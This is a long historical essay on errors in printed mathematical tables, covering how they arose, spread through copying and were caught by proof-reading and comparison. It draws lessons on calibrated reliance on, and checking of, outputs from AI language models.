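# Trusting computations you cannot redo: what the errors in printed mathematical tables teach about checking AI outputs

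## What does it mean to rely on a computation you cannot redo?

A mathematical table lists numbers worked out in advance so that people can look them up. Each number is called an entry, and the input used to find it is called its argument. In a table of square roots, for example, the argument 2 leads to the entry 1.4142. For more than three centuries, until electronic calculators displaced them in the 1970s, people relied on printed tables for much of the arithmetic in navigation, surveying, astronomy and finance. They trusted the entries, some of which were wrong. Someone who asks a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text, which produces text, code or numbers on request) for a long calculation is in much the same position, because the answer looks finished and the user wanted to avoid working it out.

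### A multiplication by table

The common logarithm of a number is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give that number. The logarithm of 100 is 2, because 10² = 100, and the logarithm of 1,010 is a little over 3, because 10³ = 1,000. To multiply two powers of 10, you add their exponents, so log(xy) = log x + log y. Someone with a table of logarithms can therefore replace a multiplication with an addition and a few look-ups.

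*Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* (Campbell-Kelly, 1987) reproduces a page from the English mathematician's table. That page is enough to multiply 1,010 by 1,030. It gives seven decimals of each logarithm, and the reader supplies the whole-number part, which is 3 for any four-digit number.

- log 1,010 = 3.0043214
- log 1,030 = 3.0128372
- sum = 6.0171586

The reader searches the body of the table for 0171586 and finds that it is the entry for 10403. The 6 in front means the product has seven digits, so the answer is 1,040,300, which is exact. When the sum falls between two entries, the reader estimates how far along the gap it lies.

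Every entry has an unavoidable rounding error of at most half a unit in the last printed place. A blunder is a mistake larger than rounding can explain. Suppose the printer had swapped two digits and set 0128732 for 1,030. The sum would come to 6.0171946, and a careful reader would get 1,040,386. The reader would have looked everything up and added correctly, and nothing in the working would show the error.

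### Who used tables, and why they could not redo them

At sea the difficulty was finding longitude, the ship's east–west position. *Precomputed lunar distance tables* (Wepster, 2012) explains one solution. The moon circles the sky relative to the stars in 27.3 days, so its angular distance from a given star works like the hand of a clock. A navigator measured that angle, looked up the Greenwich time for which an almanac predicted it, and compared this with local time. Each hour of difference is 15 degrees of longitude. But predicting the angle took many hours of calculation, and in 1765 the Board of Longitude, which judged such methods for the British state, held this against the scheme. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, moved the work ashore. From 1767 his *Nautical Almanac* printed the distances for every three hours. Computers, as people who calculated were then called, worked them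 out at various places in England. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes a second group, the comparers, who oversaw the computers. Navigators at sea could not see either group's work being done.

Other readers lacked the mathematics to recompute a table. Ezechiel de Decker, a Dutch teacher and surveyor who helped to produce the first complete table of logarithms from 1 to 100,000, wrote in his 1627 preface that he would explain how to use logarithms but not how to construct them, because many people only needed to use them (translated in Van Poelje 2005, *Adriaen Vlacq and Ezechiel de Decker*). Dionysius Lardner's 1834 article on Babbage's machine, *The Calculating Engine*, lists surveyors, architects, carpenters, miners and engineers among those who needed tables. Lardner was campaigning for a machine that would calculate and print tables, so the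 article's more dramatic claims call for caution, but the wide demand is not in doubt. Campbell-Kelly reports that Thomas Colby of the Ordnance Survey needed about 250 sets of seven-figure tables, fit for use in the field, for the survey of Ireland alone. Colby wrote to Babbage from a tent on a mountain about 2,800 feet high, complaining of wind and rain and of work that needed "quiet thought and the presence of books".

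Insurers faced a different obstacle, because they relied on records of births and deaths that they had not collected. Lewin's *Actuarial History* (2007) recounts that the astronomer Edmond Halley showed in 1693 how to price a life annuity from a table of survivors at each age. The Society of Actuaries' *Two Centuries Ago, the Northampton Table* (1983) calls Richard Price's Northampton table the earliest one made especially for life-insurance premiums. According to *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, the premiums that the Equitable Society calculated from the Northampton table were so far below its existing ones that it added 15 per cent to the new premiums to keep its income from dropping too suddenly.

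Even people with the skill, time and data to recalculate a table mostly chose not to, because it took so much work. Van Poelje finds no extensive new calculation of logarithms between the 1620s and the 1780s, though printers issued more than a hundred tables in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. When the French government commissioned a recalculation in the 1790s, it employed nearly a hundred human computers and filled seventeen folio volumes of manuscript, which it never published. Babbage owned the rare originals and was designing a machine to compute tables, but he still copied and corrected an existing French table by François Callet. Even an expert like him therefore relied on someone else for a value such as the logarithm of 73,519, as a layman would.

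Users of AI systems face the same obstacles. Someone who asks for a long calculation may have the skill to redo it but not the time. Someone who asks for a proof may be unable to follow it, and someone who asks for a forecast can't look up the outcome because it hasn't happened yet. But AI outputs differ from tables in two ways. A language model usually composes its answer for one person, but a table is the same for all its readers, so when one of them finds a mistake, it can be added to the errata, a published list of errors and corrections, for everyone to use. Also, a table entry is either right to the last place or wrong, whereas a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

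### Relying too much and too little

Researchers on automation separate trust from reliance. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A navigator may distrust an almanac and still steer by it because nothing better is available. For a single answer, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "overreliance" to mean accepting an incorrect output and "underreliance" to mean rejecting a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues also count it as overreliance when users hand over a decision they should have kept.

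Lee and See give an example of each. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a more recent example of overreliance, in which a doctor accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

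Raees and Papangelis take appropriate reliance to mean that people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. This definition works in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the answers, but it is awkward for people who cannot redo the computation. A navigator reading a column of seven-figure numbers cannot tell which one is wrong. If one entry in ten thousand is wrong, it is sensible to use them all, but a navigator who uses the wrong entry has still overrelied by this definition, because it judges each case separately.

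Calibrated reliance is a more useful standard. It means trusting an output as far as its actual reliability in that kind of case warrants, and no further. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration, and they add that trust should also differ between the functions of one system. A reader might fairly trust a book's logarithms more than its predictions of the moon. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, treats overreliance as a failure to match trust to a tool's capabilities and limits, however often the tool is used. Most of its respondents rejected putting AI-written code into service without review. To do better than trusting every output of a given kind equally, a user needs a check that helps separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

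### Ways to check an output

The most direct way to check a computation is to redo it. This needs no ingenuity, but it takes as much work as the original, so people usually redo only a sample.

An easier approach is to compare the output with another source. Babbage's helpers read the proofs of the 1827 table nine times against the tables of six earlier authors. The comparison is strongest when it is an independent check, a second computation that shares no sources, methods or people with the first. Two sources may not be enough. Wepster notes that a ship with one chronometer gets no warning when it goes wrong, and that a ship with two cannot tell which is right, so a navigator who relies on chronometers needs three. Many sailors used several methods at once. Royal Museums Greenwich's *How Did Astronomers Including Nevil Maskelyne, Fifth Astronomer Royal, Help Solve the Longitude Problem?*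 describes them using the old technique of dead reckoning (estimating position from speed, heading and time) alongside the new ones.

An internal consistency check compares outputs with one another, without needing a known correct answer. On Babbage's page the logarithms near 1,030 rise by 421 or 422 units at each step. The swapped digits imagined above would turn two neighbouring steps into 781 and 62. Table-makers looked for such errors by differencing, which meant subtracting each entry from the next to see whether the numbers varied smoothly. For a language model, the nearest everyday equivalent is to ask the same question in two different ways and see whether the answers are consistent.

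Sometimes the producer can supply a certificate, extra output that lets a reader confirm the answer with far less work than producing it took. Showing by hand that 8,633 is not prime could take two dozen trial divisions, but a reader given the factors 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

A computed result can also be checked against the world. Maskelyne tested the lunar-distance method of finding longitude on a voyage to St Helena in 1761. When the ship anchored, he reported an error of 1½ degrees, compared with errors of up to 10 degrees for dead reckoning. Arriving at the island is a very convincing check, but for a navigator, or anyone relying on a forecast, it comes too late to inform the decision.

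### What a passed check is worth

Suppose that an output is wrong with probability p, and that a check catches a fraction d of the errors and never rejects a correct output. Of all outputs, a share p(1 − d) is wrong and passes, and a share 1 − p is right and passes. Together these make 1 − pd. The chance that an output which has passed is nevertheless wrong is therefore

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Take 10,000 outputs with p = 5% and d = 80%. Five hundred are wrong, the check catches 400 of them, and 9,600 outputs pass, of which 100 are wrong. The remaining chance of error is about 1%. (If the check also rejected a tenth of the correct outputs, the figure would rise only to about 1.2%; the main cost of false alarms is the work of looking into them.)

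The chance that a checked output is wrong depends on both how many errors the check catches and how often the source makes them. If a check catches 80% of errors and passes every correct output, and the source is wrong half the time, one in six of the outputs that pass will still be wrong. So a user who knows that an answer passed the check knows rather little about whether it is right without some idea of how often the source is wrong on that kind of question.

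The fraction d is harder to estimate because it depends on the kind of error. Suppose 400 of the 500 wrong outputs are misprints, which the check always catches, and 100 are faults of method, which it never catches. Then d is still 80% and the remaining error rate is still about 1%, but running the check again would find nothing more. If instead each error had an independent 80% chance of being caught on each pass, a second pass would cut the remaining error rate to about 0.2%. The formula gives the same answer for both cases after one check, so telling them apart requires knowing how the errors arise.

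Babbage's table shows how much d can vary within one book. The helpers found 32 errors in the sheets they read just before permanent plates were cast, and eight more afterwards. If those eight were already in the type, the earlier reading had caught at most 80% of the errors. But a printer's bankruptcy and Colby's departure for Ireland had cut the proof-reading short, especially towards the end of the book. Campbell-Kelly reports that when twentieth-century bibliographers had the part beyond 100,000 checked against a better table, they found two serious errors and 450 errors of one unit in the last digit.

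## How wrong were the tables, and did it matter?

The best-known figures come from Dionysius Lardner's article on Babbage's engine. Lardner took forty volumes of tables at random from a private library, almost certainly Babbage's, and counted more than 3,700 mistakes that the publishers had acknowledged in printed errata. He also reported worse cases. Someone had recomputed a single page of the multiplication table that Charles Hutton made for the Board of Longitude and found about forty errors. One reader had found over a thousand in the first edition of the *Requisite Tables*, some thirty tables that navigators needed alongside the *Nautical Almanac*. The Board's tables for correcting observed distances of the moon from the stars came with seven folio pages of errata, which listed more than 1,100 mistakes and introduced new ones.

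Lardner used these totals to campaign for Babbage's machine. In *Automatic Computation*, the historian Doron Swade traces the emphasis on errors to Lardner's lecture tour of northern English cities in early 1834. The host societies thought the subject too hard for their audiences, so Lardner played down the mathematics and made a scandal of the errors, and his article was a write-up of the lectures. Lardner also argued that every error found implied many more not yet found. Swade objects that Lardner ignored how tables improved with use, as mistakes came to light over decades or even centuries. A book may have a long list of errata because many people have checked it.

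Lardner's totals also count all mistakes equally, whether in the first digit of an entry or the last. How serious the mistakes were depends on their kind, their size and how many entries the books contained.

### Where the errors came from

Lardner's most useful evidence is a much shorter list, of nineteen errors in Michael Taylor's tables of 1792, which gave seven-figure logarithms of sines and tangents for every second of arc. A French calculator had been preparing a similar work but gave up on publishing it when he learned of Taylor's. The manuscript later came to Babbage, and because the two works were certainly independent, Thomas Young directed the comparison that found the errors.

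Lardner attributed eighteen of them to mistakes in carrying. When a column adds up to ten or more, the person adding must carry one to the next column. Forgetting to carry makes the figure in that next column one too small, and carrying when none was due makes it one too large. The table below shows the last four or five figures of each entry.

| Error | Entry | Printed | Correct | Apparent cause |
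|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cotangent 1°35′35″ | 43671 | 42671 | needless carry |
| 2 | cotangent 4°4′49″ | 66976 | 66979 | a 9 printed upside down |
| 3–4 | sine 4°23′38″ and 39″ | 43107, 43381 | 43007, 43281 | needless carry, passed on |
| 5 | sine 6°45′52″ | 10001 | 11001 | forgotten carry |
| 6 | cosine 14°18′3″ | 3398 | 3298 | needless carry |
| 7 | tangent 18°1′56″ | 5064 | 6064 | forgotten carry |
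| 8 | cotangent 21°11′14″ | 6062 | 5962 | needless carry |
| 9–10 | tangent and cotangent 23°48′19″ | 6087, 3913 | 5987, 4013 | one slip, mirrored |
| 11–16 | sine 25°5′4″ to 9″ | 3173 to 3398 | 3183 to 3408 | forgotten carry, passed on |
| 17 | tangent 28°19′39″ | 6302 | 6402 | forgotten carry |
| 18 | tangent 35°55′51″ | 1681 | 1581 | needless carry |
| 19 | cosine 37°29′2″ | 5503 | 5603 | forgotten carry |

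Lardner's diagnosis is convincing. If a compositor (the worker who set the type) had picked up wrong digits at random, only about one in five would have been next to the right digit in value, yet every error here except the inverted 9 is off by exactly one in some column. In four entries two figures changed, as when 5962 became 6062, which a single wrong piece of type could not cause.

The nineteen errors come from about a dozen mistakes. Lardner noticed that errors 3 and 11 had each spoiled the entries after them. Both runs stop just short of a multiple of ten seconds, which suggests that Taylor's computers started from values known for every tenth second and filled in the rest by repeated addition. Errors 9 and 10 also seem to share a cause, though Lardner did not mention it. The logarithms of an angle's tangent and cotangent always have the same sum, so a computer could get one by subtracting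 the other from that sum. The wrong endings add up to 10,000, as do the correct ones, 5987 and 4013, so an error in one logarithm probably carried over to the other.

Other errors came from decisions about how many places to calculate. In 1624 Henry Briggs published fourteen-place logarithms of the numbers up to 20,000 and from 90,000 to 100,000. Adriaan Vlacq, who completed the table in 1628, gave ten places throughout. The Edinburgh mathematician Edward Sang, in *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms* (1874), explained why the tenth place was sometimes wrong. Vlacq was almost always right where he only had to shorten Briggs's figures. For the 70,000 logarithms he worked out himself, he saved labour by carrying only twelve places. With just two spare figures, the error that built up in the working could change the rounding. The exact logarithm of 20,071 has 0936 in its ninth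 to twelfth places, which rounds to 09. Vlacq printed 10, so his working must have been out by at least 14 units in the twelfth place.

Sang compared Vlacq's entries from 20,000 to 30,000 with his own fifteen-place values and found 42 errors. Forty were wrong by one unit in the tenth place. Sang could tell that the other two were misprints because the differences printed beside them fitted the correct figures. Vlacq's method had no built-in check. Six of the forty errors belong to numbers ending in zero, such as 20,280, whose logarithm has the same decimals as that of 2,028. Vlacq had already given those decimals correctly earlier in the book.

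Some later table-makers were careless about last figures even when they had the information to get them right. Campbell-Kelly calls François Callet, whose table Babbage reset, "somewhat casual" about rounding up. Babbage had Callet's last figures corrected against Georg Vega's ten-place table, but his proof-readers used Vega only up to 100,000 and compared the remaining 8,000 logarithms with Callet. That is probably why the 450 last-figure errors later found in Babbage's table were among those 8,000.

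A misprint in one table could become a rounding error in tables copied from it. In *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, Sang describes a misprint in Vlacq's entry for 52,943, which ends 85868 instead of 85468. A seven-figure table drops the last three of those figures after using them to round. The correct 468 rounds down but the misprinted 868 rounds up, so Taylor, Hutton, Callet and Babbage all had a last figure one too high.

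Errors could still enter a correctly set page during printing. Lardner points to two neighbouring entries in Vlacq where a 4 and an 8 had changed places. These were among six errors that carried over into many later tables. He inferred that the sticky inking balls had pulled out two loose pieces of type and the pressmen had swapped them when putting them back. If so, copies printed earlier in the run would have the correct digits, and two copies of the same edition could differ.

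According to Campbell-Kelly, Babbage was convinced that typesetting and printing caused far more errors than computing did. But in the two lists examined here, 18 of 19 errors in Taylor and 40 of 42 in Vlacq arose before the type was set. Babbage's view and these counts could both be right, because proof-reading compares the printed page with the manuscript, so it removes misprints but not errors already in the manuscript. A table-maker reading proofs would therefore see mostly misprints, even though most of the errors left in the published book would come from the manuscript.

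### From counts to rates

Taylor's tables give sines and tangents for every second of a right angle, which makes 648,000 entries, so nineteen errors means only about one entry in 34,000 was wrong. The comparison may have left out errors of one unit in the last place, since the list contains none.

Peter Monta typed in all 14,000 figures of an earlier table, the logarithms of 1 to 1,000 that Briggs published in 1617, and compared them with values calculated by software. Five entries had errors larger than ordinary rounding errors, and the worst was wrong by about three units in the fourteenth place. Two of the five were the logarithms of 239 and its double, 478. Briggs had evidently found the second by adding the logarithm of 2 to the first, which carried the error over.

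| Table | Entries compared | Errors | Rate | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briggs 1617 (14 places) | 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 200 | up to 3 units in the 14th place |
| Vlacq 1628, from 20,000 to 30,000 (10 places) | 10,000 | 42 | 1 in 240 | 40 of 1 unit in the 10th place; misprints of 3 and 20 units |
| Taylor 1792, sines and tangents (7 places) | 648,000 | 19 | 1 in 34,000 | 3 to 1,000 units in the 7th place |
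| Babbage 1827, beyond 100,000 (7 places) | 8,000 | 450 | 1 in 18 | 1 unit in the 7th place |
| Babbage 1827, beyond 100,000 (7 places) | 8,000 | 2 | 1 in 4,000 | "serious" |

By a rough estimate, the 3,700 acknowledged errors in Lardner's forty volumes come to between one in 400 entries and one in 1,700. Lardner wrote that the whole library of 140 volumes held over 16,000 square feet of printed figures, so forty of them would hold about 4,600. Babbage's table fits 500 entries on a page of a little over a third of a square foot. At that density the forty volumes would hold some six million entries, and at a quarter of it about one and a half million. Hutton's page was far worse. If it held 500 products, its forty errors would be 8 per cent of them. But Lardner did not explain how that page was chosen, and a reader could check any product on it with a short multiplication.

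The size of errors matters as much as their frequency. By the strict definition, Vlacq's forty last-figure errors are blunders, because rounding alone cannot account for them. Yet none of the 42 errors on Sang's list would change any figure in a seven-place table made from Vlacq. An error of one unit in the tenth place alters the seventh only when the last three figures lie on the boundary between rounding down and rounding up, which happens about one time in a thousand. Sang expected nearly 300 errors across all 70,000 of Vlacq's entries, so the expected number that would affect a seven-place table is less than one.

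Taylor's errors were larger. His worst, 1,000 units in the seventh decimal place, changes a calculated length by 0.023 per cent. For a surveyor calculating a ten-mile side of a triangle, that is about 12 feet. An error of 100 units changes the result by 15 inches, and an error of one unit changes it by a seventh of an inch.

A single user would rarely have come across even these errors. If each calculation took ten look-ups, spread evenly over the table, the user would hit one of the nineteen errors about once in 3,400 calculations. But if 250 people in a large organisation each made 100 look-ups a day in a table as accurate as Taylor's, one of them would hit a wrong entry roughly every day and a half.

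### Did the errors wreck ships?

Lardner presented the errors as a danger to navigation, though his pages on them name no ship lost because of one. Babbage's own strongest argument from errors came in an 1822 open letter to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society. Swade argues that the letter was meant to persuade a wide readership, and that Babbage's other papers from that year dwell on the machine's mathematical promise. The astronomer John Herschel had been checking tables with Babbage in 1821 when the idea of the machine arose. In 1842 he wrote to Henry Goulburn, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, with his opinion on whether the machine was worth more money. He compared an undetected error in a table of logarithms to an undiscovered rock at sea, on which nobody can say how many ships have been wrecked.

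The comparison is hard to refute, because it concerns harm that nobody recorded. But George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, did not think table-makers needed the machine. In 1842 he advised the Treasury that it was "useless", and the government soon abandoned it. The astronomers Nils Selander in Sweden and Urbain Le Verrier in France also rejected it as a way of making tables. Swade thinks Lardner did Babbage a disservice by basing the case for the machine on errors in tables, because experts found that argument the weakest. The Computer History Museum's *George Biddell Airy* calls Airy's opposition reasoned and credible but limited to practical table-making, mainly at Greenwich.

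Airy was judging a machine, so his verdict is only indirect evidence about the harm that errors did. He could have believed that errors were dangerous but that careful clerks were a cheaper remedy. Still, an Astronomer Royal who thought misprints were regularly drowning sailors would probably not have been so dismissive of a machine designed to prevent misprints.

The most specific accusation concerns John Hamilton Moore's *New Practical Navigator*, a popular British manual first published in 1772. Nathaniel Bowditch, a mathematician from Massachusetts, edited it for an American publisher and in 1802 brought out a thorough revision under his own name. In Bowditch's preface, which Richard Hubbard quotes in the magazine *Ocean Navigator*, he wrote that Moore had counted 1800 as a leap year in his table of the sun's declination (its angle north or south of the equator), which made some entries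 wrong by 23 miles. According to Bowditch, the error caused the loss of two vessels north of Turk's Island in the West Indies and brought others into serious difficulties.

The arithmetic supports the first part of the story. A navigator finds latitude at noon by measuring the sun's height and allowing for its declination, and each minute of arc is one nautical mile. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1800 had no 29 February, and a table that included one would be a day out from March onwards. Around the equinoxes the declination changes by nearly 24 minutes a day, so a one-day slip would put the latitude out by nearly 24 nautical miles, about the size of the error Bowditch reported. In late June and late December the same slip would hardly matter.

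The shipwrecks are less certain. An error of 23 miles in latitude is enough to put a ship on a reef at night, so the claim is plausible, but it rests on the word of Bowditch, who was introducing a book meant to replace Moore's. In the passage that Hubbard quotes, he names neither the vessels nor the dates.

Hubbard also credits Bowditch with finding some 8,000 errors in Moore's tables and 2,000 in the *Requisite Tables*. Charles Cotter, in *John Hamilton Moore and Nathaniel Bowditch* (1977), accepts that Moore's book was full of mistakes. A random check of one page of its traverse table, which converts a course and distance into miles north or south and east or west, turned up 27 discrepancies. But Cotter calls the errors mostly trivial, largely in the decimals, and acceptable in the navigation of the day. Even in the table for checking a compass against the rising or setting sun, no error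 exceeded half a degree. Cotter was trying to restore Moore's reputation, and he does not discuss the declination table.

Cotter and Bowditch can both be right. Thousands of errors in the decimals might never have endangered anyone, while one wrong assumption about the calendar made a whole table unsafe for part of the year, so counting the errors would not have shown which one mattered.

Shipwreck records suggest that errors in the tables were a small part of the danger at sea. In *Shipwrecks in the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Eras, 1793–1815*, Grocott (1999) analysed 913 losses of large sailing ships, excluding those caused directly by battle. He attributed 46 per cent mainly to weather and 31 per cent to navigation. The navigation cases he describes as typical do not involve tables. In one, the crew of the *Pigmy* mistook another inlet for the entrance to Plymouth. In another, a lime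 kiln on shore looked like a lighthouse. In 1804 the frigate *Apollo* and some forty ships of her convoy ran aground in Portugal when her estimated position was wrong by 141 miles after a run of 688 miles. Over the same distance, Taylor's worst error would have shifted the estimated position by about a sixth of a mile.

Grocott's evidence cannot rule out that errors in tables caused a few wrecks. He worked from newspapers and official publications, and a captain misled by a wrong entry would probably have been recorded as making a navigational error. If tables had caused one in a hundred of those 286 wrecks, that would be about three ships in 23 years, too few to notice.

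Some entries also mattered far more than others. The moon moves against the stars by about 33 minutes of arc an hour, while the earth turns through 15 degrees. An error of one minute of arc in an almanac's predicted lunar distance would therefore make the longitude wrong by about 27 minutes, or 27 miles at the equator. The 1,100 errors in the Board's lunar-distance tables could have been much more dangerous than the same number in a book of logarithms, but Lardner did not give their sizes, so we cannot tell from his total whether they were.

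### How much trust was right?

Someone using Taylor's table was right to take entries without checking each one, partly because a person recalculating a logarithm might easily have forgotten a carry too. The last figure was less reliable than the others, so a careful user would not base a conclusion on a difference of one or two units in it. When a lot depended on a result, it was sensible to calculate it again from different entries, as a surveyor can by calculating the same side from two triangles.

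A navigator using Moore's manual could safely ignore faulty decimals in the traverse table, because the ship's speed and heading were so uncertain. The declination table needed more caution, because a whole day's latitude could depend on a single entry. It was also easy to check. Bowditch compared his own declination table with the *Nautical Almanac* for four years, and a navigator with a current almanac could have checked one day's figure in a minute.

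Table-makers had reason to be much more suspicious than users. A user needs only the few entries in a calculation to be right, but a table-maker is responsible for all of them and passes any error on to everyone who buys the book. Someone who copied Vlacq's 70,000 logarithms would almost certainly have copied some errors, probably about 300. A publisher of a seven-figure table could accept most of those, but not misprints like the one at 52,943.

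Sang wanted to go further and make a nine-place table for numbers up to a million. He first thought of filling the gaps between published entries by interpolation, but he disliked depending on earlier calculations that nobody had checked. He also saw that even if Vlacq had been correct to the tenth place, the interpolated values would often have been uncertain in the seventh. He did not think errors were inevitable. Jérôme Lalande's small five-place table had been in use for seventy years, in many thousands of copies, without anyone finding a fault. For his own table, Sang started from scratch with the prime numbers, calculating their logarithms to 28 places to be sure of 25.

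## How did errors spread, and why did corrections fail to reach readers?

Sang's fresh start was unusual. For most of three hundred years, Campbell-Kelly notes, every published table of logarithms came directly or indirectly from the work of Briggs and Vlacq. Copying saved years of labour, but a misprint made in Gouda in 1628 could reappear in London or Beijing a century later. Readers often had no way of knowing that a table had been copied. John Newton, an English mathematician who published an eight-place table in 1658, sneered at Vlacq's "corrupt and imperfect copy" and explained a method of computing logarithms that readers might assume he had used. When Sang compared the two books, he found Vlacq's misprints in Newton's.

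### Six errors in nineteen tables

Babbage discovered how widely errors had been copied when his helpers, reading the proofs of his own table, kept finding the same mistakes in different books. He then looked up those numbers in every table he could find and reported the result to the Astronomical Society of London in March 1827. Roegel (2012), *A reconstruction of Charles Babbage's table of logarithms (1827)*, reprints his paper, which lists six errors that began in Vlacq's table of 1628 and that Babbage found in almost every later table.

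| Number | Last five of Vlacq's ten decimals | Correct figures | Correct ending at seven places | Ending if rounded from Vlacq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,626 | 39751 | 38751 | 39 | 40 |
| 38,962 | 13420 | 12420 | 12 | 13 |
| 57,628 | 35875 | 35475 | 35 | 36 |
| 57,629 | 10436 | 10836 | 11 | 10 |
| 63,747 | 97412 | 97512 | 98 | 97 |
| 67,951 | 58424 | 58524 | 59 | 58 |

Babbage blamed the printer for the first four errors, including the pair in which a 4 and an 8 changed places. He suspected that the person calculating had made the last two, especially the one at 67,951, because Vlacq's next logarithm is also wrong, as if someone had added the usual step to a faulty value.

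Lardner wrote in the *Edinburgh Review* that thirteen tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 all had these six errors, as did six from the Continent: two from Paris and one each from Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. Babbage's own list also has thirteen London tables and six Continental ones, but only eight of the London tables have all six errors. Taylor's of 1792 and three editions of Hutton's, from 1804 to 1822, have the first two entries right and the other four wrong. The remaining one, a small table by Edmund Wingate, seems to give Vlacq's figures cut off after the seventh decimal without rounding, which makes two of the six entries right by luck.

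Seven-place tables could inherit errors from digits they did not print. As with Vlacq's misprint at 52,943, the three decimals that a copyist dropped still decided the rounding. Vlacq's printer had mixed up a 4 and an 8 in the entries for 57,628 and 57,629. For 57,628 the last three decimals should be 475, which leaves the seventh place at 5, but Vlacq has 875, which rounds it up to 6. For 57,629 they should be 836, which rounds the seventh place up from 0 to 1, but Vlacq has 436, which leaves it at 0. Seven-place tables copied from Vlacq therefore have the first entry one unit too high and the second one unit too low, which makes the difference between them two units too small. Fifteen of the seven-place tables on Babbage's list contain both errors. Checking either entry against Vlacq would not have revealed the error, because the copyist had rounded Vlacq's figures correctly.

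The last four errors all fell in the eighth place and all changed the seventh, probably because of how Babbage's helpers searched. They were reading the proofs of a seven-place table, mostly against other seven-place tables, so they would notice a mistake in Vlacq's eighth place only if it altered the seventh. Babbage thought the pattern "a singular circumstance".

A copyist could get a wrong figure even from a correct source. The decimal part of the logarithm of 22,397 is 0.3501898500 to ten places, which the usual rule rounds up to 0.3501899 at seven places. But Roegel gives the longer value as 0.35018984999933, which is just below the halfway point, so the seven-place entry should be 0.3501898. Babbage's readers found 93 entries in Vega's ten-place table that ended in 500, close to the 90 one would expect among 90,000 entries. Rounding each one correctly required more decimals than Vega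 gave. Babbage worked out many of them to fifteen figures and settled others in Paris, using the manuscript tables that the French government had commissioned in the 1790s.

### What shared errors prove

The Royal Society's library had a table of logarithms in Chinese characters, without a title page or preface. Babbage looked up the six numbers and found the same six errors. He concluded that somebody had copied the Chinese table from Vlacq, and called this conclusion "irresistible".

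Correct entries could not have shown this, because two competent calculators will agree on them anyway, but independent tables are unlikely to share many errors. A ten-place table of 100,000 logarithms contains a million decimals, and each can be wrong in nine ways. Suppose an independent table of the same size had 300 misprints scattered at random. The chance that it would include one particular misprint of Vlacq's is 300 in nine million, or one in 30,000. For two particular misprints, the chance is about one in 900 million, and Babbage had six such matches. Assuming that errors are random is reasonable for misprints caused by loose type, but less so for mistakes in calculation, since two people following the same steps may make the same mistake.

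Babbage was right, but others had identified the source before him. Roegel (2012), in *Vlacq's tables in Chinese*, points out that Georg Vega named it in the preface to his ten-place table of 1794, where he wrote that Vlacq's work had gone through a new edition in Peking and none in Europe. Someone had offered to sell Vega a copy about two years earlier. Babbage's helpers were checking proofs against Vega's book, so Roegel thinks that Babbage could have known the answer beforehand and perhaps did. Joseph-Marie Amiot, a Jesuit in Beijing, had already invited anyone with doubts to compare the two tables in 1788. Even if Babbage did know, the Chinese table was a useful trial of the method, which gave the right result in a case where the answer was known.

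Roegel also describes a misprint in Briggs's logarithm of 80, which Vlacq copied and which then reached the Chinese table. Anyone who had only that error to go on might have named Briggs as the source, because a shared error shows that two tables are related but not which was copied from which. Here the layout points to Vlacq, since the Chinese pages have his range, his ten places and his three columns of fifty numbers. A shared error also does not show why somebody copied. A reviewer in 1829 accused the Chinese of passing off the tables as their own invention, but Jesuit missionaries had apparently translated them or supervised the translation at the court of the Kangxi emperor, and one of them described the printed book in a note dated Beijing, February 1721.

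The test can also miss copying. Vega's table has none of the six errors, so by Babbage's standard it looks independent. But when Sang checked the stretch from 20,000 to 30,000, he found that Vega had repeated 41 of Vlacq's 42 errors there, including one of the two misprints. Vega had published a long list of corrections to Vlacq, and people generally understood that he had added up all of Vlacq's printed differences to catch the misprints. Sang concluded that the compositor had set Vega's pages from Vlacq's table.

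That probably explains why Babbage's list had six entries and not seven. The misprint at 52,943 is the same kind as the one at 57,628, an 8 for a 4 in the eighth place, but Babbage did not list it. Sang found it in the 1841 printing of Babbage's own table. The proofreaders had compared that part of the proofs with Vega twice before the printer cast the plates. If Vega's book had given the right figure, they would have had two chances to notice the error. Most likely Vega had copied the misprint, and comparing books cannot reveal an error they share.

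### Reading proofs against faulty books

Babbage's proof-readers also put an error back, according to a note in the *Philosophical Magazine* of June 1827, which Roegel reprints. In the first three readings, the helpers used tables that Babbage had corrected from Vega, and the proofs correctly gave 3939 as the last four figures of the entry for 24,626. A second set of readers then used copies without that correction, found 3940, and changed the proofs to match. Later readers caught the mistake, but by then the printer had cast the plates.

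A majority vote among the books would have chosen the wrong figure. Of the seven-place tables on Babbage's list, excluding his own, eleven have 3940 and six have the correct 3939.

The error counts in Babbage's preface are less reassuring when broken down. Before the plates were cast, the readers found 32 errors, but 18 concerned the small dots that Babbage placed under figures he had rounded up, and four were in the column of differences. Only ten were wrong figures in the logarithms themselves, and eight of those were on the first sheet, before the printing works had settled into a routine. After casting, the readers found seven more wrong logarithms and one wrong difference. Apart from the first sheet, the readers found only two wrong logarithms in the five readings before casting and up to seven in the four readings after it, including at least one that they had introduced.

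Because the Irish survey needed the book at once, the first copies went out before the last readings were complete. Campbell-Kelly says that these copies included a list of eight errata, while History of Information's *The Most Widely Used Work of Computer Pioneer Charles Babbage* gives the number as nine. The *Philosophical Magazine* thought that these could "scarcely be considered as errors", since every copy contained the corrections. But readers who did not correct the table by hand before using it could still use a wrong figure.

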